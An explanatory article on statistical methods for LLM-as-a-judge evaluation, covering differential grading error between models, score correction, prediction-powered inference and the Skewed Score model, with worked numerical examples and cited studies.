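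Agreement between experts is nevertheless not an upper limit on how accurate a judge can be. Suppose two experts each give the right pass-or-fail grade 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

A perfect judge would agree with each expert 90% of the time, more often than the experts agree with each other. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) found a related pattern. A model extracted 17 kinds of information, and it was no less accurate on the kinds that human readers agreed on least.

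High agreement among experts does not prove them right, since they may all be following the same wrong answer key. It mainly makes it harder to blame a judge's disagreement with them on ambiguous items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) grouped items by how much the human raters agreed. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo matched individual raters significantly less often than they matched one another, even on the items where they agreed most, so ambiguity cannot account for all of its errors.

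## Testing whether grading errors favour some models

An agreement rate usually pools the answers of all the tested models, so it can hide a judge that is harsher on one model than on another. Suppose models A and B both answer 60% of the questions correctly. The judge passes 95% of A's correct answers but only 85% of B's, and its specificity is 0.97 for both, so it passes 3% of their incorrect answers. The scores are then

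A: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 58.2%

B: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 52.2%.

The judge grades 92.8% of these answers correctly, compared with 89.4% for the QuArch judge, but it still scores A six points above B, which is equally good. Even if B's true score were 65%, the judge would give it 56.3%, and B would still rank below A.

Grading error is differential when its rate depends on which model wrote the answer. If the error rates were instead the same for every model, with the judge passing 90% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones, two models with true scores of 70% and 60% would score 63.9% and 55.2%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 8.7, but the order would stay the same.

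A judge that agrees with experts on most answers can still rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that is right about a share r of a model's answers can still misstate the model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. If the judge is right about 95% of each of two models' answers, its ranking is certain to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 10 percentage points. The error is usually smaller than this worst case because correct answers marked wrong partly offset wrong answers marked correct.

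### Why the errors differ

Hiding the models' names from the judge doesn't prevent its errors from favouring some models, because models write different kinds of answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of AI agents' attempts at web tasks, labelled by experts. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore lose more credit than one that finishes quickly, even though the judge applies the same standard to both. Length itself may not be the cause, since long attempts may be harder to follow for other reasons.

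Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when comparing prompts instead of models. An automatic scorer checked whether responses made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. It matched the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 responses, but the share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. There were only 48 responses per prompt, so chance could explain this variation. A larger comparison on matched questions is more convincing. The difference between two prompts was 9.3 points by the scorer's labels but 2.3 by the reference labels. However, the reference labels came from another language model, so some of the scorer's apparent errors may be that model's mistakes.

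### Correcting a score

If the judge's error rates are known, one can work back from its score to the true one. The judge's passes consist of correct answers that it rightly passed and incorrect answers that it wrongly passed:

observed score = sensitivity × true score + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true score).

Collecting the terms that contain the true score gives

observed score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true score + (1 − specificity),

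and therefore

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the result depends on whether the formula uses each model's own sensitivity or the average for both.

| | Sensitivity used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | – | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| Separate correction | 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B | 60.0% | 60.0% |
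| Pooled correction | 0.90 for both | 63.4% | 56.6% |

Correcting each model's scores with its own error rates removes the unfair gap between models. Using pooled rates widens that gap from six points to almost seven, because the correction divides every gap by 0.87, whether or not it is real.

Ameur and colleagues derived the error that remains after a pooled correction. When only the sensitivity differs between models, it is

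true score × (model's sensitivity − pooled sensitivity) / (pooled sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which is +3.4 points for A and −3.4 for B. A difference in specificity adds a similar term. The ranking of two models reverses if the errors favour the weaker one by more than its true deficit. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the pooled correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 trials. The test demonstrates how badly pooling can fail, but not how often it fails on real benchmarks.

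Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not correct errors that favour some models either. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of correct answers of one kind and 40% of another, with independent errors on each run. The majority of three runs recognises 90% and 35%, so a model that writes mostly the second kind falls further behind one that writes mostly the first.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

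Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that experts have graded, which makes the corrected score less certain than the judge's score appears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. Without some small-sample adjustments, its 95% margin is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1),

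where p is the judge's score on n answers, t is the corrected score, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The expert sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of model B's answers, and both the judge and experts grade another 200, of which 120 are correct. The judge's uncorrected score has a margin of error of 3.1 points. The correction would widen this to 3.8 points if the error rates were known exactly, but they are estimates, so the margin widens to 6.3. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would fall only to 5.0.

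For model A, which the judge grades more accurately, the margin is 4.5 points. The corrected scores are equal, and if the two samples are independent, the margin on their difference is 7.7 points. The correction removed a false lead of six points, but the data can't rule out a real lead of that size.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a random 10% of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average. The researchers examined seven judges on this benchmark, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat averaging the same number of human votes. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is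 easier to judge.

The method also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the expert sample as in the answers being scored, which is not true when there is differential error. When the assumption holds, researchers can reuse one expert sample for many models, even if the models differ in how many answers they get right.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all answers and adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's grades in a random re-graded sample:

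estimated score = judge's average + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade),

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. If the judge wrongly failed 18 of model B's 200 re-graded answers and wrongly passed two, the average difference is (18 − 2)/200, or 8 points, and B's estimated score is 52.2 + 8 = 60.2%. If it wrongly failed six of A's answers and wrongly passed two, A's estimate is 58.2 + 2 = 60.2%. Each model's score is adjusted by the errors the judge made on that model.

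With the same numbers of answers as before, the margins are about 5.3 points for B and 4.2 for A, slightly narrower than with the score correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the score correction is never the more precise of the two. They also studied a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge's grades less weight when they poorly predict the experts' grades. If the judge's grades have no predictive value, PPI++ uses only the experts' average.

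Their test used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, again with 10% of the votes as the human sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the basic method and 76 to 96 with the score correction. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide without any judge. PPI++ was the best of the three methods, but these judges were too weak to add any precision.

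How much a judge can add depends on the correlation between its grades and the experts'. According to Dorner and colleagues, the best possible method multiplies the value of the expert grades by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²).

In the fire-safety study, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades. At that correlation, 200 expert grades combined with unlimited judge grades would be worth up to about 470 expert grades.

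Dorner and colleagues also proved that the factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. This limit is serious when the judge must grade a frontier model's answers without an answer key, but matters less when it has a sound one.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to nine common significance tests and released the software as evalstats. In simulations with marks from 1 to 5, ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores reported false differences most often when quadratic weighted kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range many researchers would consider excellent. One likely reason is that a steady bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when there is little random noise. Arawjo's corrected tests kept false findings near the intended rate. The software requires at least 15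 expert grades, and he advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with the experts is below 0.2.

All of this depends on the re-graded sample being random and coming from the model under evaluation. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference gives biased scores if the share of correct answers in the expert sample differs from the share in the benchmark, as it might if researchers reused another model's sample. Most versions also require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where each new pair of models is chosen based on the votes so far.

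### Two models on real questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared these methods on MMLU-Pro questions, whose true answers are known. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
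| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge ranked the wrong model first, and correcting with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from incorrect ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

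Failing to detect a difference between a judge's error rates on two models is not evidence that the rates are equal, especially when the models are close. In the mathematics result, the difference in the judge's accuracy on the two models was small enough to be chance, but pooling the error rates turned a tie into a clear lead for Qwen.

### The "Skewed Score" model

The methods so far correct a score without explaining why the judge and the experts disagree. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a statistical model for this purpose. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each grade as the result of several influences that add up:

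underlying score = baseline + grader + tested model + (grader × tested model) + item + (grader × item) + length.

They introduce these terms a few at a time, so a study doesn't have to include them all. For marks from 1 to 10, the model also estimates cut-points that divide the underlying scale into marks. An answer gets a 4 if its underlying score lies between the third and fourth cut-points. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the work, adds that the same approach suits pass-or-fail grades and counts of mistakes.

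| Term | What its coefficient measures |
|---|---|
| Grader | Whether a grader is stricter or more lenient than the others overall |
| Tested model | Which model gets better grades once graders' strictness is taken into account |
| Grader × tested model | Whether a grader favours a particular model, such as its own |
| Item | Whether a question tends to get high or low grades |
| Grader × item | Whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on a particular question |
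| Length | Whether longer answers get higher grades |

The grader × tested model coefficient measures differential grading error. For pass-or-fail grades, the underlying scale is the log odds of a pass. In the example of models A and B, experts give both models the same odds, while the judge's scores of 58.2% and 52.2% differ by 0.24 on this scale. The coefficient includes this difference because the difference appears only when the judge grades.

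The length coefficient is estimated across all graders, so a study would need to add a grader × length term to test whether the judge rewards length more than the experts do.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate their statistical model on simulated grades. In the first example, a researcher and a judge both grade 100 answers, 50 from each of two AI models, A and B. In the fitted model, the judge is stricter than the researcher and A is better than B, and the 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. In the second example, they add a judge from B's model family. Each judge seems to favour the AI model from its own family, but the intervals partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed to settle the matter.

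In another example, the model helps explain low agreement. Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was below zero, but it rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's overall strictness from the model's predictions. The graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be, which can leave a ranking unchanged.

These examples show what the method can detect, but they use simulated data, so they provide no evidence about how biased real judges are. The method also can't show which of two judges is fairer without expert grades of both models' answers.

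### Checks a benchmark can publish

The most direct check is a table of the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each tested model, with intervals. Fiedler recommends publishing this table along with the difference between models in the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is hardest to estimate for the best models because they give few incorrect answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers contains about ten incorrect ones. A judge that correctly rejects all ten could still have a true specificity as low as 69%. The table also misses any error that the experts share with the judge, such as one caused by a wrong answer key.

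Error rates by item type can show why a judge treats models differently. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% on ambiguous items, which accounted for 359 of their 406 errors. A model that often gives ambiguous answers would therefore be misgraded much more often than the overall figure suggests.

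Breaking the results down by item type requires many expert grades and can still miss a judge that favours one model within every type. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' attempts into 48 groups by length, kind of task and use of tools, and required at least five expert-labelled successes and five failures in each group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement contained only 21% of the attempts the researchers wanted to assess. Even with 4,800 labels, they contained only about 80%.

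Ranking the models again with a second judge takes little effort because it requires no experts. If the order changes, as it did for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on QuArch, the ranking depends on the judge, but the test doesn't show which judge is right. An unchanged order is weak evidence of fairness, because judges make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had three language models judge 84 cases that one grading model had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

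Shared mistakes can also favour the same models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Using one model's answers as the key overstated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, and understated those of stronger ones. Two judges of similar ability could therefore agree on a ranking that is unfair to the best model. A good reference answer should reduce this effect.

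A ranking based on expert grades avoids the judge's errors, but the expert sample is usually too small to separate close models. With 200 expert grades for each of two models that score around 60%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is almost 10 points, or less if both answered the same questions. A change in the order under expert grades may therefore be due to chance, and an unchanged order doesn't rule out a moderate bias. Prediction-powered estimates for each model get more precision from the same expert grades when the judge is reasonably accurate.

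Researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop grading. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every answer contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Someone who stops as soon as one model appears to lead will therefore often report a false lead. Ameur and colleagues offer a wider interval that remains valid however often people check it.

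They also recommend publishing a range of ranks for each model instead of a single position. The best rank in the range is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. If two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its range is third to fifth.
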